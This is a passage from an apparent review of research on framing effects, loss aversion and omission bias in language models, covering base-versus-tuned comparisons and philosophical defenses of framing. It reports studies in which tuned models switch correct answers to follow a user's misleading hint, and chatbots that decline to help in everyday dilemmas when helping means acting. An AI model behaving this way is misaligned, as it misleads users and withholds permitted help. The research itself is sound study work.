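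As models grew from the smallest sizes, framing resistance sometimes fell before it rose. In Qwen2.5 it dropped from 30% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13% at 1.5 billion, then climbed to 35% at 3 billion. In Gemma 2 it dropped from 29% at 2 billion to 16% at 9 billion, then climbed to 41% at 27 billion. The scoring may explain part of this, because irrelevant answers don't count as biased and very small models probably give more of them. Human-like errors on the trick questions also rose before they fell.

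### Calculation and judgment

The type of question explains the conflicting results better than the choice of models does. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, one option always had a higher average payoff, and in the surgeon example, one doctor had a better record. Reasoning models did well on both. Kraishan's framing questions required a judgment that couldn't be calculated, and the reasoning models showed no clear advantage on them.

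*Sparks of Rationality* fits this account. When they reasoned, models from several families more often followed basic rules of rational choice, such as preferring A to C if they preferred A to B and B to C. Reasoning also brought Qwen3-4B close to maximizing average payoff, with little sign of loss aversion. But Tak and colleagues did not compare equivalent gain and loss wordings, so their results support the point about calculation but are not direct evidence about framing.

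*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested framing more directly. Each scenario offered a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same average result, so calculating the average could not favor any of them. The paper covered five model configurations, including the reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning phase. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2, respectively, and subtracted the average score when the scenario was framed as a gain from the average when it was framed as a loss.

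| Scenario | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports final | +1.64 | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.27 | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Career change | −0.48 | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.37 |

Reasoning made little difference to Claude in three of the four scenarios, and o3 shifted almost as much as GPT-4o in the sports final. Models that more often calculated average results did not show reliably smaller effects across the scenarios. When Payne removed the stories and left only the mathematics, the effect vanished for GPT-4o and o3, the two models tested that way.

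Payne's gain and loss versions often describe different situations. In the sports final, the score is tied in the gain version, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. It is sensible for a coach to take more risks when far behind. The experiment shows that reasoning models respond to the story as well as to the numbers, but it can't show that they violate invariance.

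Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles and Kraishan only five framing questions, so a different set of questions could also change either result. A fairer comparison would give the same reasoning and conversational models many questions, each worded in two equivalent ways, including some with a calculable best answer and some without.

None of these tests is a moral dilemma. They concern money, management, medical choices, sport and diplomacy, and rarely involve trading some people's lives against others'. Earlier experiments on moral choices gave mixed results. Reasoning reduced the yes-no bias of some Claude models without reliably removing it, and step-by-step prompting on OMIT left many contradictions. On the disease problem, gpt-oss-120B showed no framing effect in Bose's experiment unless the prompt named it, but Bose did not test a conversational version.

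## Whether the biases come from pretraining or from later tuning

A chatbot might learn a human-like bias from the text it first trains on, or from the examples and ratings that developers use later. There are three main explanations. The first is that models absorb the bias from human text, as they absorb grammar. The second is that human raters prefer replies that sound human or cautious, and tuning teaches the model to produce them. The third is that the base model already has the bias, but it only appears in the model's answers after tuning.

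| Explanation | Base models | Larger models | Later tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Show the bias | Show it more, even before tuning | Change little unless the pretraining text changes |
| Ratings | Don't have it | Show it more after tuning, if they learn the raters' tastes better | Follow whatever newer raters reward |
| Storage | Have it but don't show it | Show it more after tuning, if they stored more | Keep the pattern of their base model |

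All three explanations are compatible with a bias that grows with model size, so a size trend among chatbots isn't enough to distinguish them. Comparing base models with their own tuned versions is more useful.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for three biases in *Instructed to Bias*. The first was the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four, so under expected utility theory the preference should not change. The next bias was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. The third was the decoy effect, in which adding a product that is clearly worse than one of the existing options makes people more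 likely to choose that option.

Each score is the share of answers that the bias favors when its trigger is present, minus the same share when the trigger is absent. A score of 1 is the strongest possible human-like bias.

| Model | Training after the base stage | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
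| text-davinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base model. The decoy effect changed less consistently. In Flan-T5, it rose from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy favored the cheaper product, but fell from 0.02 to −0.18 when the decoy favored the more expensive one.

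The base models' near-zero bias scores are evidence against the idea that models simply copy these biases from their pretraining text, but a model that doesn't follow the question will also score near zero. For example, GPT-3 davinci picked the last option in almost every decoy question. Among the GPT models, belief bias rose along with accuracy on the logic problems. Similarly, human-like mistakes on trick questions first appeared when models began to understand the questions.

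To help the models with the format, Itzhak and colleagues added examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt. The certainty effect in the Mistral base model then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. This is what we would expect if the bias was already stored in the base model, since a few such examples are unlikely to have taught it a new bias. But the other base models' scores stayed low.

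The same study gives little evidence on the effect of size. Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters scored higher than the 3-billion version on three of five measures and lower on two. One of the lower scores arose because the larger model did worse on the control questions, which used made-up objects.

Tests with misleading hints are stronger evidence that tuning can create a bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their tuned versions on multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a user's remark that the answer is C. It counted how often a model that was right without the hint switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B switched about 5,950 times, compared with 11 times for its base model. Three of the other four base models also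 switched less than 5% as often as their tuned versions. Because the count includes only questions that a model could answer, the base models' failure to understand the questions is a weaker explanation here.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the base models already contained the bias in a hidden form. They recorded the models' internal activity on the same prompts and tried to predict from it where the tuned version would switch its choice. The activity contained only faint hints of those switches, which is evidence against the idea that this particular bias was already present before tuning.

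The base version of Qwen2.5 7B was the exception. It switched 5,580 times, more than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so it may have learned a chatbot's habits before it was tuned. Gupta and colleagues could not test this. If this explanation is right, the effects of pretraining and tuning will become harder to separate as more pretraining text comes from chatbots.

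### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed a five-step experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and later tuning. Different base models tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases if the tuning data create them, but each should keep its own pattern, whatever data it is tuned on, if the base model matters more.

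1. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their training data and methods.
2. They tuned each model on its usual data. For OLMo this was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and for T5 it was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.
3. They swapped the data, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2.
4. They ran each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and some starting values. This produced twelve models.
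5. They scored the models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, and treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space.

Models with the same base were 1.18 units apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart, or 12% further. When the models were grouped by tuning data, the average distance was 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between them, a difference of 4%. Itzhak and colleagues also calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each model is much closer to its own group than to the other. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base and 0.028 for grouping by tuning data, and only the score for grouping by base was clearly better than chance.

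The same pattern appeared in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. So the base model shaped the overall pattern more than the tuning data did. But a silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlapped heavily, so "planted in pretraining" is a strong description of the result.

The results also differed by bias. The table gives the average of the three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

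| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.31) | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 (−0.53 to 0.27) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.19 (−0.01 to 0.52) |

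The framing effect varied with the base model, while loss aversion varied with the tuning data. Both base models showed loss aversion after tuning on Tulu-2, and neither did after tuning on Flan. Status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, is probably the closest of the 32 biases to omission bias. It did not vary consistently with either the base model or the tuning data. In OLMo it ranged from −0.53 to 0.27 across runs that differed only in random seed, so a study that tuned one model once could have reported either a strong bias or its opposite.

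Even the framing result is uncertain, because the tuning was limited. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a limited set of added weights and cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original Flan-T5, whose developers had adjusted all of its weights, scored 0.44 for framing, compared with 0.11 for their version and 0.35 for the original tuned OLMo. More thorough tuning might therefore have given T5 a framing effect as large as OLMo's.

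The two base models also differ in size and architecture, so a bias that follows the base model need not come from its pretraining text. The swap also does not show that the base model had the bias before tuning, because two base models could respond differently to the same tuning.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two Itzhak studies. They tested one model, Olmo-3-7B, across its published training stages with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They made each request 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday situations, such as asking which well-known butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They called a strong favorite a deep bias if it persisted in the everyday situations and a shallow bias if it didn't.

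The base model had deep biases, which survived rewording, on 9.8% of the requests, and the final model had them on 12.6%. Shallow biases, which were tied to one wording, rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. In this model, then, deep biases mostly dated from pretraining and shallow ones mostly arrived with tuning. If moral choices worked the same way, tuning could make a model more sensitive to wording even though its underlying preferences came from pretraining. Extending the result to moral choices is a guess, because a model that picks a different number for a raffle than for a classroom exercise doesn't violate invariance.

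### What the ratings reward

The swap experiment used versions of Tulu-2 and Flan that involved no human ratings, so it did not test the explanation that such ratings cause the biases. That explanation has two versions, and different evidence bears on each.

If raters reward human-sounding answers, as Bini and colleagues conjectured for preferences about money, tuning should make a model's choices more human-like. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted people's decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, with a larger advantage among bigger models. In 1,001 choices between two lotteries, the tuned model predicted better in 62 of 90 model pairs.

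Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches models how people think one should behave. In simple choices this is close to what people do, but in longer games people also bluff and retaliate. The lotteries are the closest of these tasks to the disease problem, and the tuned models did fairly well on them. However, they may have done better partly because they interpreted the task more accurately, and no lottery was presented in two equivalent wordings.

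If raters reward caution instead, a lean toward caution should appear when developers train on preferences between replies. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found such a lean. In its test, a user writes that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one. The text stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Base models mostly gave the two results about equal probability, while most tuned models gave a higher probability to the result that led to the harmless task.

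OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from each stage of training, so Nguyen could find when the lean began. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, it was absent after training on example answers and appeared after preference tuning. A parallel reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think, also went through preference tuning but never developed the lean. Its preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct data compared chat replies. The content of the preference data seems to have mattered more than the training method, which fits Ge and colleagues' finding that models trained for mathematics choose differently between gambles.

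The ratings and storage explanations may also be harder to separate than they seem. Developers often train a reward model on human ratings and use its scores to tune the chatbot, and the reward model also starts out as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Reward models trained on the same human ratings can thus favor different answers depending on their base model. Biases could therefore group by base model, as in the swap experiment, even if they entered through the ratings.

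### Copying an experiment described in the prompt

The copying explanation assumes that models imitate reports of human behavior. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this by describing an invented experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. Participants in the experiment had accepted or refused six coin-toss bets, each with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of $2 to $7. In one version they were loss-averse and most refused to risk $4 or more, while in the other they were "gain-seeking" and most accepted bets that risked up to $6. Each model then had to accept or refuse the same bets.

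Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated loss aversion as

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{\text{smallest loss refused}} + \frac{6}{\text{largest loss accepted}}\right).$$

A model that accepts a loss of $4 but refuses $5 has $\lambda = (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35$.

| Participants in the description | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | 1.22 to 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking | 1.07 | 0.93 to 0.94 |

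The ranges cover two versions of the description, one with 43 participants and one with 10,583. The difference in sample size had no detectable effect, although a small sample is much weaker evidence of how people in general behave.

Qwen's score almost exactly matched that of the loss-averse majority, who accept a loss of $3 but refuse $4 and so score 1.75. GPT-4o moved only part of the way. There is weaker evidence that either model copied the opposite bias. Someone who cares only about average payoff accepts a loss of $5, refuses $7 and is indifferent at $6, so they score 1.10 or 0.93, depending on whether they accept the $6 loss. Both models' scores in the gain-seeking condition lie in that range, so the description seems to have removed their loss aversion without reversing it.

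The models also copied human choices that gave no evidence of a preference. In another test, two invented currencies had equal value, and people had chosen 12 units of one over 11 of the other. The larger amount was enough to explain that choice, but both models then favored the currency that people had chosen. GPT-4o inferred a preference for that currency in all its written answers.

Labeling a behavior as a bias didn't stop GPT-4o from copying it either. The model's loss aversion rose from 1.09 with no reading to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people. The prompt told it to use only the information provided, so part of the increase may come from following that instruction. Still, the increase fits Bose's finding that gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the effect.

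All this shows that tuned models copy what they read about people in a prompt. It doesn't show whether models do the same with text from pretraining. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that tuning makes models more responsive to hints in a prompt, so this mimicry may come partly from tuning.

### Stories without numbers and numbers without stories

Payne argues that models learn biases along with the language used in particular situations. A model that had memorised the rule "gamble on losses" should apply it everywhere, but all five model configurations became more cautious when the career scenario described a loss. Payne also translated the border dispute into French without changing the facts. The models never chose the most aggressive option in the English version but chose it 12 times out of 245 in the French version, which is a small difference.

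As a control, Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation. GPT-4o and o3 then rated the three options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. When Payne made them choose, they chose the certain option every time, whether the notation described a gain or a loss, so the framing effect had disappeared.

The control is less decisive than Payne suggests. o3's answers take as given that value rises linearly with the outcome, so the problem apparently specified this. If it did, it ruled out prospect theory's curved value function and made the options equal by definition, so the forced choice only tested how the models break a tie.

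Payne's results could come from the models copying human writing, which does treat risk differently in sport and in careers, or from the models responding sensibly to each story. Payne tested no base models, so the experiment can't show when the models learned to respond this way.

### Which predictions have been tested on moral choices

Most of these experiments involve money, logic or arbitrary choices. For omission bias, the main test is Cheung and colleagues' comparison within Llama 3.1, where the chatbot showed a strong bias and the base model did not. This counts against the idea that models simply copy the bias from pretraining text, but it fits both the idea that human ratings introduce it and the idea that pretraining stores it and tuning brings it out. Two experiments missing from these studies would help. Measuring omission bias after each stage of OLMo's training, as Nguyen did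 with the coin flip, would show whether the bias appears after training on preference data. Swapping the tuning data between models and then giving them moral dilemmas would test whether the bias is stored in pretraining.

Lee and colleagues found less omission bias in the larger model of all three families they compared, which counts against the prediction that larger tuned models show more bias. Part of that drop, though, may reflect a weaker tendency to answer "no". Nguyen's coin-flip test included two of the same models, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. From the smaller to the larger, the lean toward the harmless task rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, while the omission rate fell from 55% to 30%. Raters' general preference for caution can't easily explain both changes. The preference for harmless requests and the preference for doing nothing seem to be separate, perhaps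 with separate origins.

The evidence from newer tuned models is even weaker. Under the ratings explanation, newer models could lose a human-like bias or even reverse it, as Kraishan suggests for framing. But Kraishan's questions were about management, not moral choices, and the reversal may not be real. Huang used moral dilemmas and found a smaller bias toward "no" in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic may have changed both the base model and the tuning between those releases, so the improvement fits any of the three explanations.

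Gain-loss framing with lives at stake is the least tested. The six models Chandramouli and Gernand tested were all tuned chatbots, so the 79-point gap in Llama 4 Maverick could have come from pretraining or later tuning. Meta has published the base version of that model, and running the same scenarios on it would be a good first test.

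## What copying human framing effects means for consistency across wordings

A model can't both match people's answers and stay consistent across wordings, because people's answers change with the wording. The larger the human framing gap, the more these two aims conflict.

### The price of ignoring the wording

In the 1981 disease problem, 72% of students took the sure option under gain wording and 22% under loss wording. Suppose a developer scores a model by the mean squared error between its percentages and the students'. A model that takes the sure option with the same probability $q$ under both wordings has an error of

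$$E(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.72 - q)^2 + (0.22 - q)^2\right] = 0.0625 + (q - 0.47)^2.$$

Its error is lowest at $q = 0.47$, halfway between the two human figures. There it misses each figure by 25 points, half the framing gap, so its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625.

More generally, let $G$ be the human gap and $g$ the model's gap, with the same average for both. The error is then $\left(\tfrac{G-g}{2}\right)^2$, which is zero only when the model reproduces the whole gap. Training a model to predict these choices therefore rewards it for being as inconsistent as people. The logarithmic score that developers use to train language models on text has the same effect, because it is also best when the predicted percentages equal the real ones.

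The table applies the formula to five invented models.

| Invented model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Mean squared error | Same program both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the students | 72% | 22% | 0 | 38% |
| Has half their gap | 59.5% | 34.5% | 0.016 | 47% |
| Best single probability | 47% | 47% | 0.063 | 50% |
| Always gambles | 0% | 0% | 0.283 | 100% |
| Always takes the sure option | 100% | 100% | 0.343 | 100% |

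The third model is no more consistent than a coin toss. A useful adviser would have to be more like the last two models, which predict people's choices much less accurately, but most of their error is unrelated to framing. The model that always gambles has an error of 0.283, of which 0.0625 comes from not varying its answer with the wording. The rest comes from not reflecting the disagreement among people who read the same wording.

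The conflict is milder for ordinary human samples. At the 22-point gap typical of later experiments, the best single probability for both wordings has an error of only 0.11² = 0.012. If a model's gap is larger than the human one, as Llama 4 Maverick's 79 points almost certainly is, training it to match people would make it more consistent. Matching people conflicts with consistency only once the model's gap has fallen to the human level.

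### Inferring what people value

Framing effects also make it hard to learn people's values from their choices. A survey in gain wording would suggest that most people prefer to save 200 for certain, and one in loss wording would suggest the opposite. Averaging the two gives 47%, but that figure depends on how many people saw each wording.

Economists call this method revealed preference analysis. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* shows that, under plausible assumptions, it can recover the preferences of people who choose consistently, even when wording affects other people's choices. In the 1981 figures, suppose gain wording never pushes anyone away from the sure option. Then the 22% who took the sure option under loss wording represent people who would take it under either wording, and the 28% who gambled under gain wording represent people who would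 gamble under either. The other 50% follow the wording. Among the consistent half, 22 out of 50, or 44%, prefer the sure option.

For the population as a whole, the choices show only that the share preferring the sure option lies between 22% and 72%. Goldin and Reck point out that narrowing this range requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the wording. A model that predicts all the choices perfectly has learned both percentages, but neither measures what people value.

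### Whether "200" means exactly 200

All this treats the two wordings as equivalent, which some psychologists dispute. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants made a choice affecting 600 people at risk in a war-torn region, then said how they had understood the number in the sure option. 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the options this way can sensibly take the sure option when it is worded as lives saved and gamble when it is worded as deaths. The framing effect appeared only among participants with the "at least" reading.

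Participants chose first and then reported how they had read the wording, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. A more direct test is to add the word "exactly". In Mandel's data the gap was 32 points without the word and 16 with it, but with about 38 people per group, that difference could be due to chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration. In two of those years, 63% of students chose the sure gain and 25% chose the sure loss.

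The best evidence on incomplete descriptions comes from DeKay's experiment with 1,697 US adults. The framing effect was 23.7 points with the usual descriptions and 9.9 points when both options stated how many people would be saved and how many would not. Incomplete wording may therefore explain more than half of the effect in that experiment, but not all of it. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) add in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that gambles over money also produce framing effects, even though reading "at least" into them is implausible.

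An experimenter could easily check whether language models read the number as a minimum by asking each model what "200" means in the sure option, then repeating the problem with "exactly 200".

### What a speaker's wording gives away

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if they must be true or false together, but a listener may still learn something from which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence, which holds only if the speaker's choice reveals nothing relevant to the decision.

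The argument is a short piece of probability theory. Let $C$ be a relevant fact, for example that a new treatment works better than the usual one. If speakers use wording A more often when $C$ is true, hearing A is evidence for $C$:

$$P(\text{A} \mid C) > P(\text{A} \mid \text{not } C) \;\Rightarrow\; P(C \mid \text{A}) > P(C \mid \text{B}).$$

In an invented example, half of all new treatments are better than the usual one. Doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, and the mortality rate for the rest. A patient who hears a survival rate should conclude that the treatment has a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 67% chance of being better. If the patient hears a mortality rate, the chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%.

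Speakers do choose their words this way. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die six times and describe the result. When black came up three times, 83% of people described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had one black face, compared with 36% if it had five. Black had come up more often than expected for the die with one black face and less often than expected for the die with five.

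Listeners also seem to use this information. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a basketball player who had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. The wording mattered much less to people who knew the sport well and so had less need to guess what was typical.

This defends framing effects well when people rate a single thing, but less well in the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie asked people which program they preferred and then had them describe both programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the sure option can therefore reveal the speaker's preference. But the original problem words both options as gains or both as losses, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown why this would favor one option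 over the other.

If language models respond to wording for the same reason the basketball raters did, telling them how well the usual treatment works should shrink the effect. If a model's rating still changed with the wording, that change would need a different justification.

### Choosing differently with both descriptions in view

McKenzie and colleagues also question whether a rational person must have a settled preference between every two options. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price above which they wouldn't buy it. Likewise, a person may have no firm view on whether to guarantee 200 survivors or take a chance on saving everyone. If the wording sways them, neither choice is a mistake.

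Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who see their own conflicting answers still wish to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by showing people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. About 20% changed their choice with the wording. On a scale of reasonableness from −3 to 3, these people rated such a change 1.3 on average, and the others rated it 0.1. Arguments for and against making the same choice under both wordings had little effect on either group. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question.

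Two choices that are each defensible can still be bad in combination, as in Tversky and Kahneman's paired money gambles. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it is common outside the laboratory. It may be more common with a chatbot that gives advice in many separate conversations and cannot compare them.

Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, goes further and argues that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing they describe the same thing. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to get wind for his fleet. He prefers following the goddess's will to failing his people, and failing his people to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following the goddess's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez holds that each description brings out real reasons and that a person facing a hard choice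 should be sensitive to all of them.

Reframing can also be useful. In an experiment that Bermúdez cites, researchers promised children a bigger treat if they waited. Children told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those told to think of them as yummy and chewy.

In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon can hate one aspect of the sacrifice and value another, but the sacrifice has both, and he still has to decide whether to make it.

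Bermúdez doesn't extend the defense to the disease problem, where people usually don't notice that the descriptions are equivalent. The defense also wouldn't cover most experiments on language models, because each conversation contains only one wording. Bini and colleagues did put both versions of a money problem in one prompt, but their results give no evidence that the models that reversed their choice noticed the versions were equivalent and still found a reason to choose differently.

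### Doing harm and allowing it

Omission bias needs a separate defense because acting and not acting are different choices, not two descriptions of the same choice. Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm. Philippa Foot argued for this with a pair of rescues. In one, you leave a person to die because you are hurrying to save five others. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people accept the first rescue and reject the second. Foot explains the difference by arguing that our duty not to harm people is stronger than our duty to help them.

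James Rachels objected to the distinction with a different pair of cases. One man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. Defenders of the distinction can answer that we judge both men mainly by their equally wicked motives, and that one pair of cases can't show that the difference never matters.

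Suppose the defenders are right, and harm done by acting counts $k$ times as much as harm allowed. In one version of the medical experiment by Spranca and colleagues, the risk of brain damage was 20% without treatment and 15% with it. Someone who applies this weight would decline treatment if $15k > 20$, or $k > 1.33$. With the numbers reversed, not treating is safer and everyone should decline. So a person with $k = 1.5$ could decline treatment both times without contradiction.

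That defense depends on the sizes of the two risks. If treatment cut the risk from 20% to 5%, declining it would require $k > 4$. The defense also stretches Foot's argument, which is against harming one person to benefit others, because here the same patient bears both risks.

The distinction helps even less in the deer scenario from Lee and colleagues' benchmark. If killing the deer is wrong, you shouldn't tell your friend to do it. Your duty to stop a friend who is about to do it may be weaker, but stopping them takes only a word, so staying silent is hard to justify. If killing the deer is merciful, telling your friend to go ahead isn't a wrongful harm. Doing nothing in both versions therefore needs another reason, such as trust in the friend's judgment.

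In Cheung and colleagues' everyday dilemmas, the chatbots were much less willing to help when helping meant acting. A rule against doing harm doesn't explain all of this reluctance, since leaving a call to help a roommate, for example, harms nobody.

### Predicting people and advising them

Even if framing effects are sometimes reasonable, whether a model should reproduce them depends on its use. Suppose a health agency wants to know how the public would respond to two leaflets about the same program. If 72% of people would accept the program after reading one leaflet and 22% after reading the other, a model that predicts 47% for both misses the difference. A model used for this purpose should show framing effects of the same size as people's.

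A chatbot that copies human framing effects can give two patients different advice about the same operation. Suppose one patient reads that 90% of people survive it, and another reads that 10% die. If the chatbot recommends the operation to the first but not the second, its advice depends on how someone worded a leaflet. Each recommendation may be defensible, but both patients will take theirs as a judgment about the operation. Where a doctor's choice of words might carry information, the chatbot can say so and ask how the operation compares with the alternatives.

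Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, also suggest that whether models should copy human framing effects depends on the application. They say encouraging framing could help in education or mental health, while consistency and fairness may matter more in high-stakes settings such as law.

The WildFrame dataset contains 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. GPT-4 added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each. One example is "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and eleven models then judged whether each extended statement was positive or negative overall.

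Every model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher, and the correlation tended to be higher for larger models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the lowest correlations. Adding something positive to a negative statement also swayed people and nearly all the models more than adding something negative to a positive statement.

However, these results don't show a conflict between human-likeness and invariance. Losing all your friends is new information, so it can reasonably change anyone's judgment of the prize. A model could agree with people on every WildFrame statement and still give the same answer to both versions of the disease problem. The trend toward human-like judgments in larger models may just mean that they weigh good and bad news better.

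Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, doubt that developers should remove cognitive biases from models. They argue that biases are not always harmful, since mental shortcuts often serve people well, and that a model without biases is not neutral. For example, if a self-driving car could turn and hit one pedestrian, staying on course and hitting three is not a neutral outcome.

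They write that developers could try to remove every bias or keep the ones that work well in practice. The second option requires someone to decide what counts as working well, which varies between cultures and situations.

Dentella and colleagues are right that correcting a bias involves a choice of values. A developer could make a model consistent on the disease problem by having it always choose the safe option or always choose the gamble, and the problem doesn't determine which is better.

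But their argument is weaker against invariance itself, which requires only that the model give the same answer both times, whichever answer that is. Unlike participants in these experiments, a chatbot can also tell the user that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same result, then explain the arguments for the certain option and for the gamble.

### An attempt to make answers steadier

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce framing effects by changing a model's internal activity. They first built a benchmark, FRAGILE, from 24,070 two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal duties.

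They reworded the decisions in three ways, none of which was gain-loss framing. The first retold the situation to stress a particular value. The second described one option's short-term results and the other's long-term results. The third described one option more vividly, for instance by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". They always gave the stressed value, the short-term wording or the vivid wording to the option the model had not originally chosen.

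The flip rate is the percentage of decisions that changed after rewording. The table gives it for three small chatbots. The numbers in brackets are the flip rates for plain paraphrases of the same kind of text.

| Rewording | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed a value | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Short or long term | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
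| More vivid | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |
| All three | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| All three, with the new method | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

The models' decisions were already unstable under ordinary paraphrasing. Vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did, while short-term or long-term wording changed 7 to 18 percentage points more. Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6%, but that is the figure for Llama alone, and the mean of the three models is 27.6%.

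Rewording a scenario to stress a value had the largest effect, but it didn't always preserve the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader who knows only the second description has good reason to judge the post differently, so some of the changed judgments are not violations of invariance.

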